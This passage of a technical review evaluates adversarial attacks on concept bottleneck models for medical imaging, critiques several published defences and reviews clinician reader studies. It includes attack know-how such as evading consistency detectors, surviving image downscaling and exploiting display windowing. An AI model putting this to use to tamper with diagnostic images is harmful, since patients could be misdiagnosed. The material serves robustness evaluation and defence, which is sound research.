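4. **Search hard.** Use several random starting points, at least one attack without gradients, and perturbations made on a similar substitute model. Double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. Count an image as robust only if every attempt fails. Two attacks that each fool 40% of images may together fool 80%.
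5. **Report accuracy without an attack, then success at a range of budgets.** The budgets should extend far enough for the attack to succeed almost always, where that is possible.
6. **Report every finding, and name the worst.** Suppose an attacker can falsify each of ten findings in 10% of images, and these are different images for each finding. The average is 10%, but an attacker who doesn't mind which finding is wrong succeeds every time.
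7. **Compare the CBM with an ordinary network.** Both should have the same backbone, the main image network, and the tester should train each with and without adversarial training. Rasheed and colleagues' ranking on birds reversed after adversarial training, so testing only one condition can mislead.

| Attacker's goal | What must stay the same | Success expected with an unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|
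| Falsify a finding | Nothing | 100% |
| Falsify a finding | The diagnosis | 100%, if the model gives some real image the same diagnosis without that error in the attacker's way, that is, with the finding at its false value |
| Change the diagnosis | Nothing | 100% |
| Change the diagnosis | All displayed findings | 0% if the label predictor receives only the displayed values; otherwise it depends on the model |

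In the second row, the attacker could succeed by submitting that other image, so an attack that fails must use a poor search method. The ordinary network doesn't predict findings, so it can be tested only in the third row. A useful extra control is a network that predicts both the findings and the diagnosis without computing one from the other. It would show whether any difference comes from learning the findings or from forcing the diagnosis to depend on them.

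### Grey levels, thresholds and rare findings

An attack budget on a 0 to 1 scale allows a different number of gray steps depending on the file's bit depth. Many medical images have 12 bits, or 4,095 steps from black to white. A budget of 0.005 is about 20 steps in these images, but about 1.3 steps in an 8-bit photograph. The tester should also round and save the attacked image before checking whether the attack succeeded.

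Radiologists rarely look at all 4,096 grey levels at once. They choose a window, a narrower range that the screen stretches from black to white. A budget of 0.005 allows a change of about 20 levels. If the window covers 400 levels, that change is 5% of the visible range, or about 13 of 255 steps on the screen, which is about ten times as large as it would be if the screen showed the full range. Windowing can also help an attacker. If the model receives the full range and the radiologist sees only the window, changes to pixels that are fully black or white on the screen may be invisible at any size.

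Resizing matters because the attacker alters the stored file, but the model often receives a smaller copy. If software shrinks a 2,048 by 2,048 X-ray to 512 by 512 by averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels, a pattern of alternating brighter and darker pixels cancels out. But a perturbation designed for the small image survives if the attacker repeats each change across the whole corresponding block. A test that perturbs only the small image doesn't show which changes to the file would work.

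Continuous findings need a threshold for what counts as false. A threshold with clinical meaning, such as a change from mild to severe narrowing of the joint space, would be safer than the fixed change of 2 that Sinha and colleagues used. Clinicians should choose it before the attack runs, and it should exceed the usual disagreement between two readers. The test should also limit how far the model's grade can move, because a change from 1.6 to 2.4 makes the disease appear noticeably worse even though both values round to grade 2.

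A random sample can contain very few examples of a rare finding. If 2% of patients have a finding, 500 images contain about ten examples of it. Even if the attack removes none of the ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The tester should therefore select extra images with rare findings and report the results on them separately.

### What no failures in 500 images would show

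Suppose an attack fails on all 500 test images. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

So the attack might still succeed on about 0.6% of images. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but images of the same person are not. If everyone in Koh and colleagues' knee test set contributed the same number of images, a random 500 would come from only about 420 people. Using one image per patient avoids the problem. It is just as important that no patient appears in both the training and test sets, because a model may be unusually stable on a knee it was trained on.

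The 0.6% applies only to the attack the tester ran. A better attack could succeed on all 500 images, and a larger sample would not reveal this. Testing with random noise would reveal even less. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

### Results for ordinary medical classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, December 2025) benchmarks five ordinary networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 2,637 images for training and 660 for testing. The paper describes the test as AutoAttack, but its settings list only APGD-CE and Square Attack.

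Without adversarial training, the networks were 85% to 90% accurate on clean images. Under the strongest attack, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.3% or less for four of them and to 12.7% for ConvNeXt, a newer design. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained versions.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
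| DenseNet121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns show why testing with PGD alone is not enough. ResNet50 kept 66% accuracy under PGD but only 28% under a stronger attack.

Other results look wrong. FGSM, which is supposed to cause errors, raised ResNet50's accuracy by 23 points and EfficientNet-B2's by 34. The software may have processed clean and attacked images differently, or the attack may have been faulty. EfficientNet-B2 also did worse on clean images than a model that always predicts "benign", which would be right about 55% of the time. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that a network's design largely determines how well adversarial training works. ConvNeXt's results are at least consistent, but the other four networks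 can't be ranked reliably from single training runs with these irregularities.

Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, report better results for X-rays of bone fractures. They took five networks that other researchers had made robust on everyday photographs, froze them, and trained only a new final layer to recognise fractures. Under PGD at 4/255, these models kept 69% to 87% accuracy, while an ordinary network fell from 93% to 0%. The same approach would be easy to try with a post-hoc CBM, which also adds a simple layer to a frozen network. But Najafi and colleagues tested only PGD, and the skin-lesion results show that PGD alone can miss much of a model's vulnerability.

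The CBM experiments on medical images also used weaker attacks than AutoAttack. Sinha and colleagues' knee attack takes fixed steps from the unaltered image and has no random restarts, and Hu and colleagues ran only ten steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues came closer by running APGD-CE through their whole pipeline, but they used only this one of AutoAttack's four attacks and tested it on generated images of birds.

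Using a weak attack undermines evidence that CBMs are robust much more than evidence that they are vulnerable. Under the same conditions, a stronger attack could only lower the 89% accuracy that Hu and colleagues' model kept on skin lesions, and could only raise Sinha and colleagues' 62% attack success rate on knee findings.

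## What the proposed defences gain and cost

A defence can protect a CBM's findings, its diagnosis or both, and protecting one can weaken the other. In the three main proposals, Sinha and colleagues train the concept predictor on attacked images, Sridhar makes the label predictor less sensitive to changes in the concepts, and Hu and colleagues clean each image before the model classifies it. None of them reports an attack designed to defeat its defence, so the gains are best read as upper limits.

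### Training on images with falsified findings

Sinha and colleagues blame the weakness they found on gaps in the training data. A dataset may show black wings on many birds, but not on birds of every size and shape, and an attacker can look for images that fall into the gaps. Their defence, robust concept learning, fills some of the gaps with attacked images. It is a form of adversarial training in which the inner attack targets the concepts instead of the label. Starting from a copy $\tilde{x}$ of each training image, it repeats this step with a small step size $\eta$:

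$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L_C(g(\tilde{x}), c)\big)$$

The outer step then adjusts the model to lower three errors at once:

$$\gamma\, L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x), c\big) + L_C\big(g(\tilde{x}), c\big)$$

The first two terms are the label error and the concept error on the original image. The third is the concept error on the attacked image, which trains the model to predict the same bone spurs when an X-ray is slightly altered.

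In the first half of training, $\gamma$ is 0 and only the concept predictor learns. In the second half, $\gamma$ is 1 and both parts learn, at a lower learning rate. The team calls this schedule hybrid training and hopes it will combine the more robust concepts of sequential training with the accuracy of joint training.

Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess at some of it. In the paper's pseudocode, the third term is the label error on the attacked image, not the concept error. Using the label error makes little sense in the first phase, because it would adjust the concept scores to suit an untrained label predictor. The paper also doesn't state how many steps the training attack takes.

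The table shows how often the erasure attack succeeded and how large the errors were without an attack. The knee errors are typical errors on a continuous scale, and the bird errors are percentages.

| Training | Knee findings erased | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird concepts erased | Bird label error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 62% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 66% | 19% | 13% |
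| Sequential | 54% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 56% | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid | 54% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 59% | 21% | 11% |
| Robust, joint | 5% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 32% | 27% | 19% |
| Robust, hybrid | 1% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 23% | 28% | 18% |

Nearly all of the gain in robustness comes from training on attacked images. Without them, the two-phase schedule is no more robust than sequential training. The team did not try the simplest combination, which is to train the concept predictor on attacked images, freeze it and then fit the label predictor.

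On the knee data, the defence raises the grade error modestly, from 0.40 to 0.45, which is about the level of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. It also makes the findings slightly more accurate, so the trade-off is good for a model valued mainly for its findings. On the bird data, both errors are 7 points higher than with undefended hybrid training, although Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of defended and undefended models as similar.

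The knee results may overstate how well the robust hybrid model resists attack. When the attack targeted all ten findings at once, it shifted them by an average of 0.0019 in this model, about 300 times less than in the undefended joint model. The concept predictor still has to respond to real differences between knees, so an attack that barely changes the findings in up to 5,000 steps may be stuck. The erasure rate of 1% at every budget also suggests gradient masking, but the average shift grew with the budget, from 0.0019 to 0.0051, so the attack was not completely blocked. An attack with no budget limit would help show whether gradient masking explains the results.

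The 1% also depends on the generous threshold of 2 for counting a shift as an erasure. A shift of 1.5, nearly three times the model's typical error, would count as a failed attack.

The defence was trained against an attack that raises the error on all concepts together, without regard to the label. It was tested against an erasure attack, which is designed to lower one concept while keeping the label. The defence therefore carried over to an attack with a different goal, which is some evidence of real robustness. But both attacks follow the sign of the gradient in small steps from the original image, and the team did not try random restarts, black-box attacks or other search methods.

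The paper also does not report how often an attacker can change the defended model's grade. Measuring this would be an easy way to check the other figures. The grade depends only on the ten findings, so if it is true that no attack moves them by more than a few thousandths, the grade should hardly change.

### Moving the diagnosis away from its boundary

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, protects the label. It adds a penalty to training that favours models in which the concepts have to move further before the label changes. With $\delta_c$ as the shortest such shift, the penalty is:

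$$L_S = -\log\big(1 + \|\delta_c\|^2\big)$$

A longer shift lowers the total loss, and the logarithm makes each further increase count for less. The concept and label errors both have a weight of 1, and Sridhar varied the weight of the penalty. These are the main results on 15 bird species:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Reported shift needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
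| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

Sridhar's abstract reports that the required shift rises from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single setting achieves both. The setting with a required shift of 4,250 loses 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the one that loses only 2 points has a required shift of 14.3.

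The largest figures also contradict the accuracy next to them. Replacing a picture's scores with those of a picture the model labels differently changes the label, and this shift can't exceed 17.7, the furthest apart that two lists of 312 scores can be. A required shift of 4,250 would therefore mean that the model gives every picture the same label, and such a model could not be right 61.6% of the time on 15 species.

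The likely cause is Sridhar's formula for a chosen label, which requires that label to beat all the others by the same tiny amount. Suppose the chosen species has to gain at least 1 point on species A and at least 0.5 on species B. Raising the first concept by 1 gains a point on both, which completes the attack. But if the formula requires a gain of exactly 0.5 on B, another concept has to cancel the extra 0.5. If the only other concept that separates A from B has a weight of 0.0001, its score would have to fall by 5,000. Training that rewards large values of this formula can therefore produce enormous numbers without moving the real boundary.

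Even 14.3 is not believable. Its square is about 204, so the shift would have to change at least 205 of the 312 scores, and a typical picture would have to be that far from the nearest scores with a different label. Fifteen species cannot be so far apart, because at most 56 of the 105 pairs of species can differ on any yes-or-no concept, which means two species differ on average in at most 166 concepts.

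The gains in the earlier rows are more plausible. A weight of 0.075 nearly doubles the required shift with no loss of accuracy, and 0.079 quadruples it but lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, though the same formula may inflate these figures too. Sridhar does not report concept errors for the defended models, so any loss of accuracy in the findings is unknown.

Making the label resist changes in the concept scores also makes it harder for a clinician to change the label by correcting concepts. Each correction moves one score by at most 1. In a model where changing the label requires a Euclidean shift of 1.97, the clinician must correct at least four concepts, and at 14.3 the clinician would have to correct at least 205. SPECTRA also helps an attacker who wants to falsify findings without changing the diagnosis, because the scores can move further before the label changes and reveals the attack.

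Finally, moving the concept scores further does not necessarily require a larger change to the image. Sridhar's bound on the image change depends on $L$, the limit on how fast the scores can change as the image changes, which the paper never measures. Training could increase both $L$ and the distance the scores must move. For example, if training made the sigmoid for a concept 20 times as steep, a score of 0.55 would become 0.98. The score would then have to fall almost ten times as far to reach the cut-off of 0.5, but the attacker would need the same change to the pixels.

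The only evidence from images is the pair of perturbed albatross photographs, which fool the undefended model but not the defended one. If Sridhar computed the perturbations on the undefended model, the photographs are weak evidence, because a real attacker would compute new perturbations for SPECTRA.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Hu and colleagues built their Stable Vision Concept Transformer specifically for medical diagnosis. It starts from a label-free CBM on a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. A language model, GPT-3, proposed the concepts, and after filtering there were between 21 and 82 for each dataset. The defence handles each new image in four steps:

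1. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.
2. A diffusion model, the type of network behind Stable Diffusion, estimates the noise and removes it.
3. The classifier computes the concept scores and the diagnosis from the cleaned image.
4. The process repeats with fresh noise to make the result more stable.

Adding noise about as large as the attacker's perturbation disrupts its carefully chosen pattern, and the denoiser then makes the noisy image look more like an ordinary one.

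The table shows results under a perturbation of 10/255 on the four kinds of medical images from the team's label-free CBM test. The second column is the label-free CBM with noise and denoising added, and the third is the complete model. As before, the change in concept scores is relative to their original length.

| Medical images | Accuracy, label-free CBM | Accuracy, with noise and denoising | Accuracy, complete model | Concept change, label-free CBM | Concept change, complete model |
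|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.2% | 97.2% | 40% | 17% |
| CT scans | 65.1% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 72% | 71% |
| Blood cells | 75.6% | 80.4% | 92.7% | 69% | 51% |
| Retinal scans | 90.6% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 41% | 36% |

Noise and denoising alone add only 1.5 to 4.8 points of accuracy. The rest of the gain appears only when Hu and colleagues make a second change, which gives the label predictor the network's ordinary image features as well as the concepts. Let $h$ be the list of image features. The concept scores are $W_c h$, where $W_c$ is a matrix, and the label predictor is linear, with weights $A$ for the features and $B$ for the concepts. Its output, leaving out constants, is:

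$$A h + B W_c h = (A + B W_c)\, h$$

An ordinary linear classifier on the image features can produce exactly the same output, so the label predictor does not need the concepts. This explains how the model reaches 99.1% on clean skin images, compared with 93.6% for the label-free CBM. But like Opsahl and Antun's hybrid models, it has a path around the bottleneck that an attacker could target. The second column of the table is the relevant one for a true bottleneck.

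The concepts became much more stable on skin lesions, but this depended on the concept list. With two other machine-written lists, the concepts in the complete model changed by 33% and 26% instead of 17%, compared with 41% for the label-free CBM both times. On CT scans, the concept scores were hardly more stable than before, but the complete model found 71% of positive Covid-19 cases under the perturbation, compared with 58% for the label-free CBM.

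Hu and colleagues also prove that enough noise makes a model stable, meaning that for every change to the input up to a certain length, the most important concepts mostly remain the same and the diagnosis keeps nearly the same probabilities. They report no certified radius for any image, and with noise this weak, the radius would be tiny. If the noise is added to the pixels and 99.9% of the noisy copies agree, Cohen and colleagues' smoothing formula guarantees the diagnosis up to a length of about 0.1. A change of 10/255 in every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 15. The theorem therefore can't cover the perturbations in the experiment, and the protection against them is only an empirical result.

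Those perturbations may not have been attacks. Hu and colleagues write in the main text that they used PGD with ten steps of 2/255, but in the limitations section they write that they tested only Gaussian noise. If they tested only Gaussian noise, the figures show tolerance of random noise, which would also explain why the undefended model performed so well. If they did use PGD, the test was still weak, because an attacker who knew about the defence would average the gradient over many rounds of noise and denoising, and the paper describes no such attack.

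It is unclear how much extra computation the defence needs. Hu and colleagues list the same 17.56 billion operations per image for the ordinary network, the label-free CBM and the complete model. This figure appears to leave out the denoiser and the repetitions. Their settings include five trials, and if these are the repetitions, the main network alone would need about 88 billion operations per image.

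Zhang and colleagues found some independent support for noise as a defence. On generated bird pictures, averaging predictions over noisy copies made both a CBM and an ordinary network more accurate under APGD, especially when the attack was strong. This worked for attacks on the latent code and on the generator's concepts. The team was studying certificates rather than defences and did not explain how the attack dealt with the randomness.

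### Looking for unusual findings

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when its concepts look wrong. The idea goes back at least to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a way to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's answer. In an appendix, the researchers used FGSM to make images that a network misclassified as zebras. The concept measurements for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, and the researchers suggested using this difference as an alert.

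*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason to expect such traces. The team made 42,000 attacked images for five networks trained on everyday photographs, using PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a gradient attack similar to PGD. The networks were not CBMs, and the "concepts" were recurring patterns that software found among their internal features. The attacks' effect grew from layer to layer. In the last layers of two networks, the similarity between the features before and after PGD fell to nearly 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When an attack made a network classify fire trucks as taxis, a new pattern appeared that the team could not interpret.

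The changes also depended on the attacker's target. Most of an attack's effect on the features lay along a small share of the possible directions, and moving the features along the most prominent of these was enough to change the label. For a given target class, the directions were similar across attacks and starting images. A detector could therefore learn to recognise attacks that target a class such as "taxi", whatever the starting image. Mikriukov and colleagues did not build such a detector, and they found that the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes smaller perturbations, altered the fewest patterns.

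Two later papers did test detectors. *Concept-SAE* (2025) uses uncertainty, measured by the entropy of a concept score $s$:

$$H(s) = -s \log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Entropy was higher on images attacked with FGSM and on images that the model got wrong, and the detector outperformed earlier methods. But FGSM is a single-step attack, and an attack with more steps can produce false findings with low entropy. If it moves a bone-spur score from 0.95 to 0.05, the entropy is again 0.29 bits, so the detector cannot pick up the change.

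*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes ConceptLens, a check before classification that uses phrases made up of "this is an image of" and the label the attack produces. The tests covered six standard attacks on small everyday photographs. A classifier with a separate check is harder to fool than one without, but an attacker with access to the classifier and the check can search for a perturbation that fools both.

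For a CBM, the natural check is whether the combination of findings makes medical sense. Someone who knows about the check can add it to the attack. If $D$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ the level that triggers the alarm and $\mu$ a weight, the attacker maximises the original goal minus a penalty:

$$\mathrm{goal}(x+\delta) - \mu\, \max\{0,\ D(x+\delta) - \tau\}$$

More directly, the attacker can also take the ten finding scores of a real patient with the desired diagnosis and search for a perturbation that reproduces them. A detector that examines only the findings cannot flag these scores unless it would also flag the real patient's. It can still make the attack harder. In the melanoma example, a shift that also made the findings look benign was about three times as long as the shortest one. A detector that also examines the network's internal features has more information, but Mikriukov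 and colleagues point out that attackers could target those directions too.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle in a clinic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and attackers tamper with one image in 10,000. For every 10,000 images, radiologists would get about 500 false alarms and at most one real alarm. Many of the false alarms would probably involve patients with rare combinations of findings, for whom a delay or a dismissed result could be especially harmful. An insurer looking for fraud could tolerate more false alarms than a hospital, because it can audit a suspicious claim without delaying treatment.

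### Training against broken rules

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) write rules for how concepts and labels should relate, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and calculate how well the model's scores satisfy them. PGD then searches for image changes that break the rules, and the model is trained on the altered images. An equivalent rule for knees might be that a severely narrowed joint cannot be grade 0.

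A rule that specifies which concepts go with which label can guard against two important failures in a concept bottleneck model, false concepts and false labels, because an attacker who falsifies either one can break the rule. It can't guard against an attack that changes both consistently, for example by making the model miss a malignant mole's warning signs and classify the mole as benign.

The rule-based method was tested on handwritten digits and traffic signs, using ordinary networks with added concept outputs. On attacked traffic signs, it raised the F1 scores of five networks from 0–0.11 to 0.66–0.94. Ordinary training on PGD images did better for every network, though sometimes only slightly. The scores for one network were 0.87 with ordinary PGD training and 0.69 with the rule-based method. On clean images, the rule-based method was about as accurate, except that some training runs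 of one digit network failed altogether.

A control experiment makes it doubtful that the rules themselves provide the robustness. Dankworth and colleagues also trained networks on images altered to obey the rules more closely, which should have worked less well than training on images altered to break them. On attacked traffic signs, it worked as well or better in two of five cases. The rules may help more against shortcuts. When the team added a small coloured rectangle to each class of sign, rule-based training scored up to 2 points higher on clean images than PGD training.

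The attack results probably overstate the protection. Some retrained digit networks scored above 0.99 on attacked images, far above the 89% that Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept under their strongest white-box attack. This suggests that Dankworth and colleagues computed the attacked images on the original networks and did not run a new attack on the retrained ones. The method would be worth trying on knee images, where the grading scale supplies rules, if each defended model is attacked anew.

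### The defences compared

| Defence | Data | Attack used | Gain | Cost | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust concept learning (Sinha and colleagues) | Digits, birds, knee X-rays | Gradient attacks on the concepts with the label held fixed | Knee findings erased: 54% to 1% with hybrid training | Knee grade error up from 0.40 to 0.45; both bird errors up 7 points | No |
| SPECTRA (Sridhar) | 15 bird species | Calculated shifts in concept scores; two perturbed photographs | Required shift up from 0.46 to 1.97, if the formula is reliable there | 1.5 points of accuracy; corrections have less effect | No |
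| Stable Vision Concept Transformer (Hu and colleagues) | Skin lesions, CT scans, blood cells, retinal scans | Ten-step PGD or Gaussian noise; the paper contradicts itself | 7 to 17 points more accurate than a label-free CBM under perturbation | The diagnosis can bypass the concepts; repeated denoising | None described |
| Averaging over noisy copies (Zhang and colleagues) | Generated birds | APGD | Higher accuracy under attack | Many predictions for each image | Unclear |
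| Uncertain concept scores as an alarm (*Concept-SAE*) | Ordinary image networks | FGSM | Better detection than earlier methods | False alarms | None described |
| Training against broken rules (Dankworth and colleagues) | Digits, traffic signs | PGD | Traffic-sign F1 under attack up from at most 0.11 to at least 0.66 | Less robust to PGD than ordinary PGD training; some failed runs | No |

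## Whether clinicians who see the concepts catch the errors

No defence tested so far stops every attack, so a hospital using a CBM would still rely on clinicians to notice false findings. Supporters of named concepts expect this to work, because a bone spur stays visible on the film despite faint noise, and a radiologist can correct the model's score for it. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) similarly think that, for medical images in general, an expert may easily catch noise that changes a model's answer, because the answer no longer matches the image.

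Sceptics doubt that a busy clinician will compare the model's findings with the image. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement would have been better, which is known as automation bias. Named findings could make this worse, because a wrong diagnosis looks more convincing with three supporting findings than it does alone, and an attacker can choose findings that fit.

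### One radiologist and 60 chest X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, extended their lung cancer model ClinicXAI to five diseases and healthy scans. The new model, XpertXAI, uses a decision tree to predict the label from 17 concepts. On 3,590 test X-rays, its F1 score was 0.842 for concepts and 0.866 for diagnoses, compared with 0.740 for diagnoses by an ordinary Inception V3 network.

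A radiologist with more than ten years of experience then rated XpertXAI's explanations for 40 X-rays with cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The explanations got a 3 for every healthy X-ray and for most of those with cancer. The radiologist's only criticism was that XpertXAI sometimes confused masses with nodules. Most of the heatmaps made for the ordinary network got a 0.

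These ratings suggest that XpertXAI's findings make sense to a radiologist, but they don't show that a radiologist would catch a false one. The team attacked none of the images, and the radiologist rated explanations instead of making diagnoses. The radiologist had probably also chosen the concepts, and could easily tell a heatmap from a list of words.

XpertXAI shows the radiologist only the two concepts with the highest scores, but its decision tree receives all 17. An attacker might therefore be able to change the diagnosis by altering scores that the radiologist never sees.

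### Dermatologists with named criteria

The largest reader study of a model like this is in dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect visual criteria such as grey patterns or white lines. The model diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma criteria, so it is effectively a CBM with a fixed rule as its label predictor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%.

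In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three rounds. They worked first without the model's help, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and the criteria behind it, which the software also outlined on the image.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
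| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis clearly helped, but adding the criteria made no significant difference to accuracy. The criteria did raise the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%.

The last row matters most for attacks. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in about two thirds of cases. Agreement was 4.8 percentage points higher when they saw the criteria, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. Some of this agreement may not be automation bias, because a lesion that misleads the model may also mislead a dermatologist working alone. Still, these results give no evidence that named criteria help clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

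Clinicians also disagree about the criteria so often that disagreeing with a displayed criterion gives them little reason to suspect tampering. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the criteria chosen for the same lesion, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It averaged 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. Showing the model's uncertainty may not help much either, since clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones.

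How much the criteria helped also depended somewhat on experience. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) benefited most. Accuracy fell most among clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy, who are probably also the least able to check a criterion against the image.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with a model's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of the 76 did worse. The team suggests that this version helped more because it showed only the explanation the model was most confident about. But the dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds,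 so familiarity may have contributed to the gain. The model also had an extra output layer for the diagnosis, so this may not have depended only on the criteria.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations on screen, the dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the model and 22.7 when they disagreed. They apparently looked more closely when they disagreed. This is reassuring if an attack produces an absurd diagnosis, but less reassuring if the findings are plausible, because a dermatologist who sees nothing to disagree with may not look again.

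Both studies used ordinary errors, and an attacker can select errors that are harder to spot. But faint noise could also make a model miss an obvious melanoma, which a dermatologist would probably recognise regardless of the model's output.

### Radiologists looking for altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested clinicians on attacked images, though without a CBM. They trained an image generator to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. An ordinary classifier misclassified the altered images in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right.

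Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side before judging 440 new mammograms. The table shows the share of images they identified correctly.

| Years in breast imaging | Altered images, before training | Altered images, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
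|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Training raised the average detection rate by only 3 points and made the radiologists about 5 points worse at recognising real images. One reader, with 12 years of experience, improved substantially while becoming only slightly worse at recognising real images. Taking longer did not reliably help. The most successful reader finished the first mixed set in 51 minutes, while the least experienced one took 136 minutes and recognised fewer images of both kinds.

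Detection could be worse in a clinic, where nobody expects half of the images to be fake. It could also be better, because a radiologist usually has earlier scans and the patient's history.

These results can't show whether named findings help clinicians catch errors, because the radiologists made no diagnoses and saw no model output. As with *CT-GAN*, comparing a CBM's findings with the image might not expose the tampering, since the findings can be correct for the altered image.

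### What a correction can repair

Noticing a false finding is only half of the task, because the correction must also lead to the right diagnosis. Consider a simplified knee model with two findings, joint-space narrowing $n$ and a bone spur $s$, each scored from 0 to 3. The numbers are invented, but they reflect how much knee grading depends on the joint space:

$$\text{grade} = 0.9\,n + 0.15\,s$$

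The knee has severe narrowing and a moderate spur, and an attacker has lowered both scores.

| Situation | Narrowing | Spur | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Attack, nothing corrected | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Radiologist corrects only the spur | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Radiologist corrects only the narrowing | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |

Correcting the narrowing brings the grade back to about 3, but after an equally accurate correction to the spur, the grade still rounds to 1. A radiologist who corrects the spur and sees the grade barely change might take this as confirmation that the disease is mild. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check.

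Entering the correct value can also make the grade worse if the label predictor uses the score in an unexpected way. Suppose joint training has produced a model that gives severe narrowing a score of 1.5 and compensates by doubling the weight to 1.8. The grade for the same knee is still 3.0 without an attack. But a radiologist who sees 1.5 and enters the true value of 3 gets a grade of 5.7, which is off the scale. A milder version of this happened in Koh and colleagues' joint model with a very low concept weight, where entering true values slightly increased the error.

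Training the label predictor on true concepts reduces this problem, because the predictor learns from the same kind of values a clinician enters. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, a model trained this way had the lowest error once all ten findings were corrected, although its error was slightly higher than the other models' before any corrections. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one made corrections less effective, and the team could not explain why.

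Partial correction is especially risky when an attack has falsified several findings and kept the diagnosis the same. Take the earlier melanoma model, with the margin $m = 2\,c_{\text{border}} + 1.5\,c_{\text{asymmetry}} + c_{\text{veil}} - 2.5$. A lesion has an irregular border and a blue-white veil but is symmetrical, and the model scores it 0.9 for border, 0.1 for asymmetry and 0.9 for veil. The margin is 0.35, so the diagnosis is melanoma. An attacker raises asymmetry to 0.6 and lowers the veil to 0.2:

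$$m = 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 - 2.5 = 0.4$$

The diagnosis is still melanoma. A dermatologist now notices that the lesion is symmetrical and sets asymmetry to 0, but overlooks the missing veil:

$$m = 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 - 2.5 = -0.5$$

The model now classifies a melanoma as benign because the dermatologist made an accurate correction. Restoring the veil as well would bring the margin back to 0.3.

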